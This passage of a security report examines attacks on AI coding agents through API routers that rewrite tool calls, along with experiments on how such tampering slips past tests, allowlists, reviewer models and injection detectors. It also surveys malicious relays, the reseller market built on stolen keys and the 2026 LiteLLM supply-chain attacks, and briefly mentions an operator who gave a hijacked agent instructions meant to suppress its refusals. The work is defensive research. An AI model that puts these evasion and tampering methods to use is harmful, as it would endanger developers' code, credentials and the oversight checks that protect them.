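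The most realistic test used bugs in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, from the SWE-bench Verified subset of the benchmark. Of 18 Django bugs, 12 allowed the kind of edit the attack requires, and testing five models on each gave 60 runs. The researchers scored each run with the project's public tests, which developers rely on, and with a hidden check for a security weakness such as cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider's code run in another visitor's browser.

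The hidden check failed in 10.5% of the runs without tampering and in 69.0% of the runs with it (95% confidence interval 57.6% to 77.4%). Tampered patches passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with 58.1% for untampered patches (61.0% in another passage of the same paper). The true uncertainty is probably wider than this interval, because the 60 runs consist of five attempts at each of 12 bugs, and attempts at the same bug are not independent.

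The 69.0% counts every run that failed the hidden security check, whether or not its patch worked, so it is not the rate of silent success, in which a vulnerable patch passes the public tests. If 69.0% of runs failed the security check and 51.7% passed the public tests, the rate of silent success on Django is between 20.7% and 51.7%, and even the lower figure is serious.

Luo and colleagues gave each model 100 problems from APPS, a large collection of programming exercises. In the tampered runs, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened code, while no solution from the untampered runs did. The share was lower among all tasks, at 72.6%, because the agents did not submit a solution to every problem. Of the solutions they did submit, 96.5% were insecure, which implies submissions on about three-quarters of the tasks. Since 62.4% of the tampered runs passed the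 tests, roughly 62% of all tasks ended with passing tests and insecure code. Untampered runs passed 65.4% of the time, so a developer watching the pass rate would hardly have noticed the tampering.

These exercises are short and self-contained, whereas a patch to Django has to fit into a large existing program. The Django results are therefore the better guide to professional work, despite the small sample.

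Luo and colleagues also used the ordinary Claude Code program to follow one case, a bug in how Django joins pieces of text for display on a page. The model wrote a correct repair that neutralises any code hidden in the text. The router changed the function in a single line, so Django treated the text as safe and displayed it unchanged. The comment above the line still described the safe version, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. This happened with each of the five models.

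The gap also appears outside programming. The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an assistant working in banking, office software, Slack and travel booking, and the Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests agents in ten professional roles. In both, an attack succeeds when the agent carries out an action that the attacker chose. On AgentDojo, rewriting one field succeeded in 72.5% of cases, and the agent still completed the user's own task in 50.3%. On ASB, rewriting succeeded in an average of 89.1% of cases across five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 61.9%, and the other four ranged from 94.4% to 99.4%.

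Prompt injection succeeded far less often on ASB, in 42.6% of cases when the attacker added text to the user's input and 28.1% when the text arrived through a tool's output. Luo and colleagues caution that these results are not directly comparable with those for changed tool calls, because only injection has to get past the model. The figures are good evidence that training against prompt injection gives no protection to tool calls on their way back from the model, but they cannot be used to rank the two attacks, which need attackers in different positions.

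Newer models have since replaced the five models, and success rates on them would differ somewhat, but better training alone would not close the gap.

### What the user's side can do alone

Fu and colleagues tested two protections that users can add without the provider's help. One is an allowlist, which permits a command only if every web domain and package name in it is on an approved list. The other sends each proposed call to a second model for review, along with a short description of the task and the recent calls. The first stage of this review leans strongly towards blocking, and the second reconsiders the calls that the first blocked. Unlike the agents' built-in review, this one used a direct connection to the reviewing model, so the router could not alter the verdict.

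The researchers tested both protections on Claude Code in its most permissive mode. The table shows the share of injected calls that each one blocked, and the last column shows the share of blocked calls that were harmless.

| Protection | Substitution | Appending | Polished injection | Distribution alignment | Harmless calls among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
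| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

The last column does not measure the share of all harmless calls that the protection stopped, so it is not a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. The raw counts are more useful for deciding whether the protection is tolerable. Under substitution, the allowlist wrongly blocked 231 calls in 1,200 runs, or about one for every five runs. Kimi-2.7 Code wrongly blocked as many as 582, or nearly one for every two runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked between 74 and 82, or about one for every 15. Developers are likely to turn off a protection that interrupts them every second session.

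An allowlist of this kind can check only domains and package names. The 123 malicious calls that created or edited files, 31% of the samples, had neither for it to check, so they would pass however good the list is. A shell command that uses only what is already on the machine would also pass.

Review by a second model has a similar blind spot. In these experiments, calls to edit existing files never triggered a review, so no reviewer could have stopped 49 of the 400 malicious calls. Most reviewers also did worse when the router kept the model's own text and actions around the injected call, and bare substitution was the easiest attack for them to catch.

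This review is only useful if the connection to the reviewer is direct, but some people use routers because they cannot reach a provider directly. They would need a reviewer from another company that they can reach, or a model on their own machine. The results are somewhat encouraging here, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lighter of the two DeepSeek models, blocked nearly as many malicious calls as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and wrongly blocked fewer than half as many harmless ones.

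Liu and colleagues tested three of their own protections, and Crosley reports the figures from the full text. One protection, the policy gate, is a fail-closed allowlist that blocks any shell command that downloads from an unlisted domain or installs an unlisted package. The researchers tested it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 malicious ones. Half of the malicious commands were plain payload injections and half were swapped dependencies. The gate blocked all the malicious commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones.

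That is far better than the 31% to 44% that Fu and colleagues found for a similar idea, probably mostly because the samples differed. Liu and colleagues tested malicious downloads and installations, which are exactly what the gate inspects, while Fu and colleagues also included insecure edits and commands that fetch nothing. When Liu and colleagues tried an attacker who knew about the gate, for example one who kept the harmful file on an approved domain, the gate stopped none of the samples. They still call it the strongest protection that a user can deploy immediately, and they describe it as a coarse filter for obviously risky commands.

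Crosley adds that such a gate has to check package names as well as domains, or it will miss a swapped dependency. Crosley also notes that in Claude Code, if the gate crashes or times out, the command proceeds as if there were no gate, so in an auto-approved session it runs.

Anomaly screening gives each tool call a score for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random-looking arguments. It flagged 89.0% of plain payload injections, 50.0% of swapped dependencies and 50.9% of calls altered under conditional delivery, along with 6.7% of harmless calls. When tightened to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no swapped dependencies.

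Because nearly all tool calls are harmless, even a false-alarm rate of 6.7% means that most alarms are false. If a router alters one call in 1,000, the screening raises about 75 false alarms for every true one. An agent that makes 200 tool calls a day would set off about 13 false alarms daily. Liu and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which calls to look at first, which seems right.

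The append-only log stores each request and reply with the router's address, connection details and a hash of the raw reply, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so even a heavy user could keep years of them. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it lets the user find out which sessions went through the suspect router, which commands arrived and which credentials were exposed to the router. Crosley advises removing secrets from the log and storing it where the router cannot reach it.

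All of Liu and colleagues' figures for these three protections come from synthetic data that their own scripts generated, so it is unknown how well the protections would work against real malicious routers.

Luo and colleagues tested detectors of the kind used against harmful text, setting each to a 5% false-alarm rate and applying it where it worked best. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability caught 30% of the tampered solutions on APPS and 9% on Django. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection caught 2% and 9%, and a set of fixed policy rules caught none. The detectors had very little to flag because the tampered code was valid and plausible.

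Defences against prompt injection did somewhat better on AgentDojo, but the agent completed fewer user tasks. Against Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting succeeded in 74.6% of cases with no defence. Placing markers around outside data, or repeating the user's request after it, lowered this to about 52% but also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 87.2% to about 70%. CaMeL, which has the model write a small program and then controls what data the program may use, initially held the attack to about 14.5%, but the agent completed only 37.9% of user tasks, and none in travel booking. When the researchers aimed the tampering at the program that CaMeL executes, the success rate rose to 50.1%.

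### Why content cannot establish origin

Better detectors would raise some of these numbers, but no detector on the user's machine can always tell whether the model or the router wrote a call. Let f be any check that runs there. It takes the call c′ that arrived, along with anything else on the machine, such as the task and the earlier conversation, and returns "accept" or "reject". Suppose c′ is an edit that leaves out one safety step, a mistake that models also make on their own. Then auth_S(c′) is 1 if the model wrote the edit and 0 if the router substituted it. All of f's inputs can be identical in the two cases, so f gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong about the edit's origin in one of them.

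The router also delivers the explanation x, so it can have a model rewrite x to match the changed call c′. Even a careful reviewer might then miss the change, though they could catch an appended command by its mismatch with the explanation.

A changed tool call can leave signs outside the content of the response. Luo and colleagues point out that rewording the text after a change takes another call to the model, which roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn. Users who can see the provider's own billing records could look for such turns, but a reseller's customers can't, because the reseller issues their bills. Delay is a weaker clue, because 74% of the extra delay fell within the normal variation of router traffic.

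Establishing a tool call's origin requires something sent with the call that the router could not have made, such as a signature from the provider. Luo and colleagues propose such a signature, and they justify it more by this argument than by the poor scores of any particular detector.

Content checks are still useful because they can catch dangerous commands regardless of who wrote them. For example, an allowlist can block a harmful download even if the model itself chose it, whereas that download would pass a check of the provider's signature.

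Content checks also make attacks harder. An attacker who controls a router can no longer insert a download from any domain, and must either place the file on an approved domain or make a subtle change to the code. Many attackers will not make that effort while so many agents approve their own commands, since a plain injection is enough against those agents.

For now, the best option for someone who has to use an untrusted router is to require a person's approval for shell commands and installations, keep allowlists of domains and packages, and send whatever remains to a reviewer over a direct connection. The experiments did not test these defenses together, and some attacks would get past more than one of them. For example, an insecure edit to an existing file, like the single changed line in the Django case, would pass the allowlist and never reach the reviewer, so the person approving the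 edit would have to notice it by reading the code.

These checks do not protect against secret exfiltration. They inspect the response, and a router that only copies traffic returns exactly what the provider wrote.

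## Intermediaries that are hostile or careless from the start

An intermediary that puts its users at risk may be hostile, careless or compromised. The operator of a hostile one set out to steal from users or run code on their machines. The operator of a careless one means no harm but leaves an opening, for example by keeping a guessable password or buying model access without asking where it comes from. A compromised one has an honest operator, but intruders have broken in, as they did at LiteLLM in March 2026. The line between careless and compromised is blurry, because a relay with a guessable password becomes compromised as soon as an intruder logs in.

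Choosing a router more carefully helps less against carelessness than against a hostile operator, because the weak point may be at a supplier the user has never heard of.

### A survey of 428 routers

Most of what researchers know about hostile routers comes from the market survey by Liu and colleagues. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

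According to Crosley, the researchers registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. The agent worked on a random selection of the researchers' own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, so the model had ordinary reasons to run commands and install packages. The researchers executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A second agent then sorted the flagged runs into harmless rewriting, possibly malicious and confirmed malicious. A router counted as injecting code only if it had turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. This rule excludes routers that merely convert between formats, as well as suspicious cases that the researchers could not settle.

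To catch routers that only copy what they read, the researchers planted canary credentials, which are keys monitored for any use. They let keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, pass through the routers in the agent's traffic. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these keys, so later AWS activity under one of them meant that somebody had copied it. The researchers also planted the private key of a wallet holding less than $50 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which anyone with the key could spend. This method could not detect a router that copied a key but never tried to use it.

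The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (of 28) | 95% interval | Free routers (of 400) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 0.1–18.3% | 8 (2.0%) | 0.9–3.9% |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 0–12.3% | 2 (0.5%) | 0.1–1.8% |
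| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 0–12.3% | 17 (4.3%) | 2.5–6.7% |
| Led to the emptying of the planted wallet | 0 | 0–12.3% | 1 (0.25%) | 0.01–1.4% |

The groups may overlap, so between 18 and 27 of the 428 routers did at least one of these things.

For the single paid router, the ends of the interval are the values of p that solve

1 − (1 − p)^28 = 0.025 and (1 − p)^28 + 28p(1 − p)^27 = 0.025.

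One of the 28 paid routers injected code, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 18.3% for the share of paid routers that do so. The sample is also too small to show whether paying for a router makes a user safer. If the nine injecting routers were distributed at random among the 428, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was paid. The absence of AWS-key cases among paid routers is equally weak evidence, because 28 routers with the free routers' 4.25% rate would produce no case 30% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of paid routers inject code, a survey would need to test about 150 of them and find none that do.

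These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the researchers did not choose routers at random. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the survey, calls it a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source programs, sub2api and New API, dominated among the free ones. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise services and invitation-only routers, so their rates are weak evidence about a company's own gateway or a large marketplace. The rates also weight every router equally, so a free relay with ten users counts as much as a Taobao seller, and some of those sellers have more than 30,000 repeat purchases.

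The sample of 428 routers also clearly covers only a small part of the market. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports the 80,000 in its title and a narrower count of just over 10,800. Both figures count servers rather than businesses, and one operator can run many servers.

Conditional attacks make the true rate higher than the observed rate, but the survey gives no way to estimate by how much. If the probes expose an injecting router with probability s, the observed 2.1% corresponds to a true rate of 2.1%/s, which is 4.2% for s = 0.5 and 10.5% for s = 0.2.

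The 2.1% is a rate for whole routes, so it may overstate the share of operators who are themselves hostile. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that a planted key could have leaked at any hop behind the router under test, or that an automated scanner could have picked it up from an insecure system along the way. Injected code could also have come from any of those hops. The risk to a user who sends a password through one of these services is the same either way.

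### A second survey finds no injected code

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues, who checked 20 relays for swapped models, also looked for injected code. They sent each relay up to 50 requests per model about package names, shell commands, web addresses, encoded content and installation. Automatic screens flagged suspicious replies, which the researchers then read in context. In the first round they judged all 64 flagged replies harmless, including 16 from the official APIs. Over two rounds they confirmed no injection in 3,332 replies. If the replies are independent, the upper 95% limit on the injection rate is 0.09%.

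That limit is a share of replies, and the replies came from only about 20 operators. The first round screened 19 relays and found none injecting code, which gives an upper limit of 14.6% on the share of relays that do. If 2.1% of relays injected code, a sample of 19 would include none of them 67% of the time, so the two surveys do not contradict each other.

Wu and colleagues rightly refuse to pool their results with those of the earlier survey. They sent standalone requests with no long history, no planted secrets and no agent that executed commands, so many triggers could not have fired. They also tested a different kind of relay, with an English-language site, payment by credit card or PayPal, and a deposit of at most $15. All their requests came from the United States.

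Wu and colleagues did find a problem that content screening would have missed. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay. Every call named the harmless placeholder tool that the request declared, none recurred in the second round, and the official APIs returned none. Clumsy translation between message formats could explain the calls, but an agent that executes whatever it receives would still have acted against its owner's setting. The researchers advise making the agent itself reject calls that the request did not permit.

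Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted. At the six services whose balances the researchers could read, the charge matched the reported usage to the cent. One of these six was also among the five, so its customers paid for the extra tokens.

### Where cheap access comes from

The relays in the first survey are what Chinese customers call 中转站, or "transfer stations". Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* explains that Anthropic does not offer its models in mainland China and asks for a phone number, a foreign credit card and sometimes a live identity check. Students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers therefore go through resellers, some of which charge as little as 10% of the official price. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, one occupant of an ordinary Beijing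 office building counted six such resellers among its roughly 30 tenants.

Some prices are lower still. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar that is roughly $60, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13, which seems to be the figure in yuan.)

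Resellers can't profitably buy access at the official price and sell it at a twentieth of that, so they must get it another way. In 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one source, stolen accounts and keys, from cases it had handled. Thieves take over a developer's account through phishing or malware that collects saved passwords, or buy the account from a broker. They then create new API keys, switch on more models, remove the spending limit and disable alerts and logs. Others look for existing keys in code repositories and badly secured file shares, or publish poisoned npm packages that collect keys from every machine that installs them. The station then adds the stolen keys to the pool behind its router.

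In some of Unit 42's cases, a transfer station was using an exposed key within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim noticed and stopped them. Providers often set no default spending limit and bill at the end of a cycle, so a theft can continue for weeks. Victims are unlikely to get the money back. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report from the identity provider Okta, describes a software architect who opened a $25,000 bill in April and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, which may be one of Unit 42's cases.

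Other sources of access involve no stolen keys. Willison (2026) lists free trials, unprotected customer-support chatbots, stolen credit cards and payments the buyer later reverses. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* mentions operators who buy flat-rate subscriptions and sell the unused capacity to dozens of customers. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* quotes a reseller named Poison Claude, which pools cloud accounts that each come with $100 of free credit and charges 5% to 15% of the official price.

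Much of this can now be done with ready-made software. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access through a website or app into an API, drawing on 64 services. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026. About a fifth of the 1,588 routes to a model that the study traced could choose or rotate between accounts, which lets an operator use up one free allowance after another. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly forbade at least one of the practices involved.

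On 210 of those routes the project also emulates tool calls. The model returns plain text, and the project's code converts it into the structured field that the agent executes. This need not be malicious, and many people run such projects only for themselves. But the intermediary writes every tool call on these routes as part of its normal operation, and there is no original from the provider to compare it with.

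Nobody has measured how much of the market runs on stolen keys and how much on free credit or shared subscriptions. Unit 42 learns about the trade from companies that have been robbed, so its account naturally emphasizes theft. IBTimes UK notes that the people who alleged payment fraud offered no evidence of how common it is.

Relays with low prices might also make money from logs of customers' sessions, which Qian suggests may have become a commodity, useful for training other models and for fraud. The security company SOCRadar points to collections of Claude's reasoning that appear to come from relay logs and are posted on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. This evidence is circumstantial, and IBTimes UK notes that systematic collection and sale remain unconfirmed.

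A higher price doesn't prove that an intermediary is honest either. One shadow API that Zhang and colleagues tested charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini but returned answers that matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

### A leaked key and forty decoys

Operators who use cheap capacity usually want to save money rather than harm customers, but two experiments by Liu and colleagues show how customers can be harmed anyway.

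In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Strangers used it for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 and for more than seven Codex sessions. As the account's owners, the researchers could see that at least one of those sessions contained several credentials. People who buy from a transfer station probably expect that its operator can read their work, but they may not expect that the rightful owner of a stolen key might read it too. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether the key had been used by a router operator, an unrelated finder or somebody further along a chain. Because the trial used a single key, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

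In the second, they set up their own relays with the faults of a careless operator. Some ran a vulnerable version of claude-relay-service on 20 domains, and others ran Sub2API and CLIProxyAPI with weak passwords on 20 IP addresses. These programs are popular. SOCRadar mentions eight public repositories for reselling access, with about 172,000 GitHub stars in total, including claude-relay-service and CLIProxyAPI.

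The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. The researchers attributed some of these to routine scanning. Other people's relays then began sending real work through the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and replies. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, which exposed 99 different credentials. An operator could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions, and in the 401 that approved tool calls automatically, the simplest rewriting would have been enough. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled fingerprints of the data.

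Many of the developers behind these sessions had presumably configured some other router, whose operator, or the operator's supplier, had found an open relay and used it as free capacity. An attacker could deliberately leave a weak relay on the internet for this purpose. The attacker would need no shop, customers or reputation, because resellers looking for cheap supply would send their own customers' traffic through it. A router that passes a careful test one day can therefore send its customers' traffic through a hostile machine the next without its operator knowing.

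Some of the 440 sessions may have come from people who knew they were using a stranger's server, though how many is unknown. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* reports that three separate operators hijacked the lab's decoy servers between March and May 2026 and used them to power hacking tools. Two ran automated programs for breaking into systems, and the third ran a Codex agent with instructions meant to suppress the model's refusals. Liu and colleagues did not measure what share of routers relies on capacity found in this way, so the likelihood that an ordinary customer's requests pass through such a server is unknown.

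### Customers who share one key

A router's normal design can also be careless, even when its passwords are strong and its suppliers are trustworthy. Model providers use prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning of a long prompt so that later requests with the same beginning cost less. The reply reports how many input tokens came from the cache. Providers keep different customers' caches separate, but when a router forwards everyone's requests with one key, the provider treats all the router's customers as one customer.

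Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested the consequence with two accounts of their own, which they call Alice and Bob. Alice sends a long random text P, Bob sends P, Alice repeats P, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If the four replies report cached tokens in the pattern

[0, h, h, 0], with h > 0,

then Bob has learned that somebody behind the same key had already sent P. The pattern [0, 0, h, 0] shows that the router kept the two apart.

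None of the five open-source gateways tested gave customers separate provider keys by default. With a shared key, all five leaked in this way, for both OpenAI and Anthropic models. On OpenRouter, the leak appeared for 12 of the 28 model labels tested, and those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

The leak reveals much less than the router's operator can see. Bob learns that some customer sent a text he already has, such as a company's confidential system prompt, but not which customer, and he can learn this only until the provider discards the stored copy. Caches usually require a long match, but coding agents easily meet that requirement because each request begins with the same public instructions. To learn text he doesn't already have, Bob must guess the continuation piece by piece. Sun and colleagues did this on one live route, recovering eight consecutive positions of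 a target they had planted, a total of 16 bits, which is far less than a conversation. Still, any paying customer could try it, even if the router's operator is entirely honest.

Separate keys alone do not solve the problem. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a router with more customers than separate caches has to make some of them share. Sun and colleagues propose that the router add a marker derived from each customer's identity, placed after the public instructions so that customers can still share the cached copy of those. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Every router in the chain has to preserve the marker. In one of their tests, an inner relay overwrote it and the leak came back.

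## Trusted gateways that are broken into

A company that runs its own gateway avoids anonymous resellers and can give each team its own provider key. Intruders can still break in, and a gateway gives them access to more than any single application would. LiteLLM is the best-documented case. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026 and again in October, and others attack companies' existing installations.

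### What a gateway holds

A gateway concentrates trust because it holds credentials and access that would otherwise be spread across many places. Besides seeing every message, a LiteLLM gateway holds the keys for every AI provider a company uses and controls who may use which model, as ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains. LiteLLM supports about 140 providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*.

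Suppose a company has 50 applications that use models. Without a gateway, each application holds its own provider keys, and somebody has to track, renew and cancel them. A gateway stores the provider keys in one database and gives each application a gateway key, which an administrator can restrict to certain models, limit to a monthly budget and cancel.

Suppose a company has n applications, and each year intruders break into each one with probability p and into the gateway with probability g, all independently. Without a gateway, the chance that at least one application leaks provider keys is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a chain of routers. With a gateway, it is g. For n = 50 and p = 1%, the chance without a gateway is about 39.5%, and a gateway would have to be very badly run for g to come near that. But the gateway raises the expected number of applications whose messages an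 intruder can read from np to n(p + g − pg). If g is also 1%, that number roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1.0, because the company has exchanged fairly frequent small losses for rare large ones in which a single break-in exposes all 50 applications.

Gateways also collect credentials by accident. On March 18, 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that affected companies with their own content filters. If a filter returned the whole request, the gateway copied the request's headers, including API keys in plain text, into its spending logs and into any monitoring system connected to it. People without access to the gateway's key store could then read keys in the logs.

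### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically on every new version of their software. In late February an attacker exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and obtained a powerful access token, according to SOCRadar. Aqua replaced the affected credentials, but not all at once, and a group named TeamPCP used the access that remained. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that on March 19 the group published a poisoned version of Trivy and moved 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Projects that requested the scanner by one of those labels got the malicious code without changing anything on their side.

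LiteLLM's build system had not pinned Trivy to an exact version. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and its technology chief, Ishaan Jaff, gives two further causes. All steps of the build shared one environment, and that environment contained the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, including those for PyPI. Trivy could therefore read them, although a scanner doesn't need to publish anything.

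On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's build system. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM, but 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, keys for logging in to other machines, database passwords, credentials for the large cloud platforms, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the code also spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed backdoors.

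A programming mistake exposed the attack, and without it the malicious package would probably have stayed available for longer. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this froze the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, who traced the problem to the new package and published the finding.

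Most of the danger was to people who did not run the gateway. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs) was safe because it pinned its dependencies to fixed versions, and the company's hosted service was also safe. Anyone who installed the package from PyPI that day without specifying a version was at risk, including developers who had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework or tool server that depended on it.

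Explanations of the cause differ. McMahon thought LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised", researchers cited by BoostSecurity looked first at Dholakia's GitHub account, and LiteLLM at first suspected a takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account. From outside, the use of stolen publishing credentials is hard to distinguish from the takeover of a maintainer's account. LiteLLM's later explanation is the best supported, since it accounts for how the credentials leaked and connects the leak to the attack on Trivy five days earlier. However, Dholakia and Jaff presented it only as their current understanding.

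Accounts of the exposure time differ as well. LiteLLM says that the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but it advises anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for infection. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions an investigation for Google's ADK, a toolkit for building agents, that found a window of more than six hours. Company mirrors and caches may have kept serving copies after PyPI stopped, though that is a guess. It is safest to use the longest window when searching old build logs. The search script in LiteLLM's post covers only 08:00 to 12:44 UTC by default, so a user who changed only the date would miss more than three hours of the risky period given in the same post.

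The extent of the theft became clearer in August. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen archive of 153 gigabytes and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations, but eSecurity Planet notes that other research groups' estimates vary considerably. A link to a domain also does not establish that thieves entered that company's systems, since some of the keys will have expired and some may have belonged to a supplier or a single employee.

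On March 26, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a vulnerability from the campaign to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and on July 2 the FBI issued a notice, according to SOCRadar. A company that waited to replace its keys until its name appeared in an August dataset had left them usable for four and a half months.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

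LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. It replaced its publishing credentials, separated testing and security scans from publishing, and moved to PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which lets a named build process upload packages without a stored password. It also began signing its Docker images. IT-Administrator's *Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode* adds that releases went through a private repository and that only one account, tied to a specific office laptop, could publish them.

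On October 21 the same process released a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), which LiteLLM calls the canonical account, traces the attack back to May. The Hacker News quotes it at length in *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

LiteLLM had built an Agent Platform, on which coding agents take engineering tickets and propose code changes. By May 27, when the company published Dholakia and Jaffer's article about the platform, the agents had been working for three weeks and covered roughly 30% of the tickets that engineers used to handle. The same day, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing the platform's master key into a public GitHub repository. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

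Revoking the key would have prevented the attack. Overwriting the file could not, because someone might already have copied the key. The team knew the key had to be removed, so the failure to revoke it looks like an oversight. The key still worked 136 days later, and an expiry date would have made up for the mistake.

On October 10, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that the platform used to submit the agents' proposals. A token for that job only needs permission to propose changes to a few repositories, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and LiteLLM admits that it was "not scoped down". If the platform had used a separate account with narrow permissions, the attacker could only have proposed bad code, which a reviewer could have rejected. The platform used the owner's personal token instead, perhaps because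 that was the quickest way to get a new system going.

The owner's token gave the attacker control of every repository in the organisation. That evening the attacker started build jobs on temporary branches (side copies of the code) that sent out the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker deleted the records of those jobs minutes later. The build system must have had access to the tokens, much as it had to the publishing credentials in March. The usual safeguard is to limit such secrets to approved branches, but an owner can normally remove that limit. An alert on deleted build records would have been more useful here, because the attacker published nothing for another 11 days.

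A LiteLLM release normally required one engineer to start it and the account on the office device to approve it. In the week of October 21, the company changed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish bug fixes more often. Later that week, the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

Under the old rule, the attacker would have needed a device they did not have. That might only have delayed the attack, since the owner of a GitHub organisation can usually change who must approve a release. The owner's token was enough to switch off the protection of the main code and to obtain the other two tokens. The controls were therefore not very independent, although LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat several independent ones. It is unknown whether the attacker had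 been waiting for the rule to change or was lucky.

On October 21, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, the attacker changed the release process so that it took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", an imitation of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The process built the package from the imitation, signed it, and published it on PyPI at 11:39 and as Docker images at 11:46. The build records contained the false name, but there was no check to block a release from the wrong repository. Such a check needed to be outside the control of anyone who could edit the release process.

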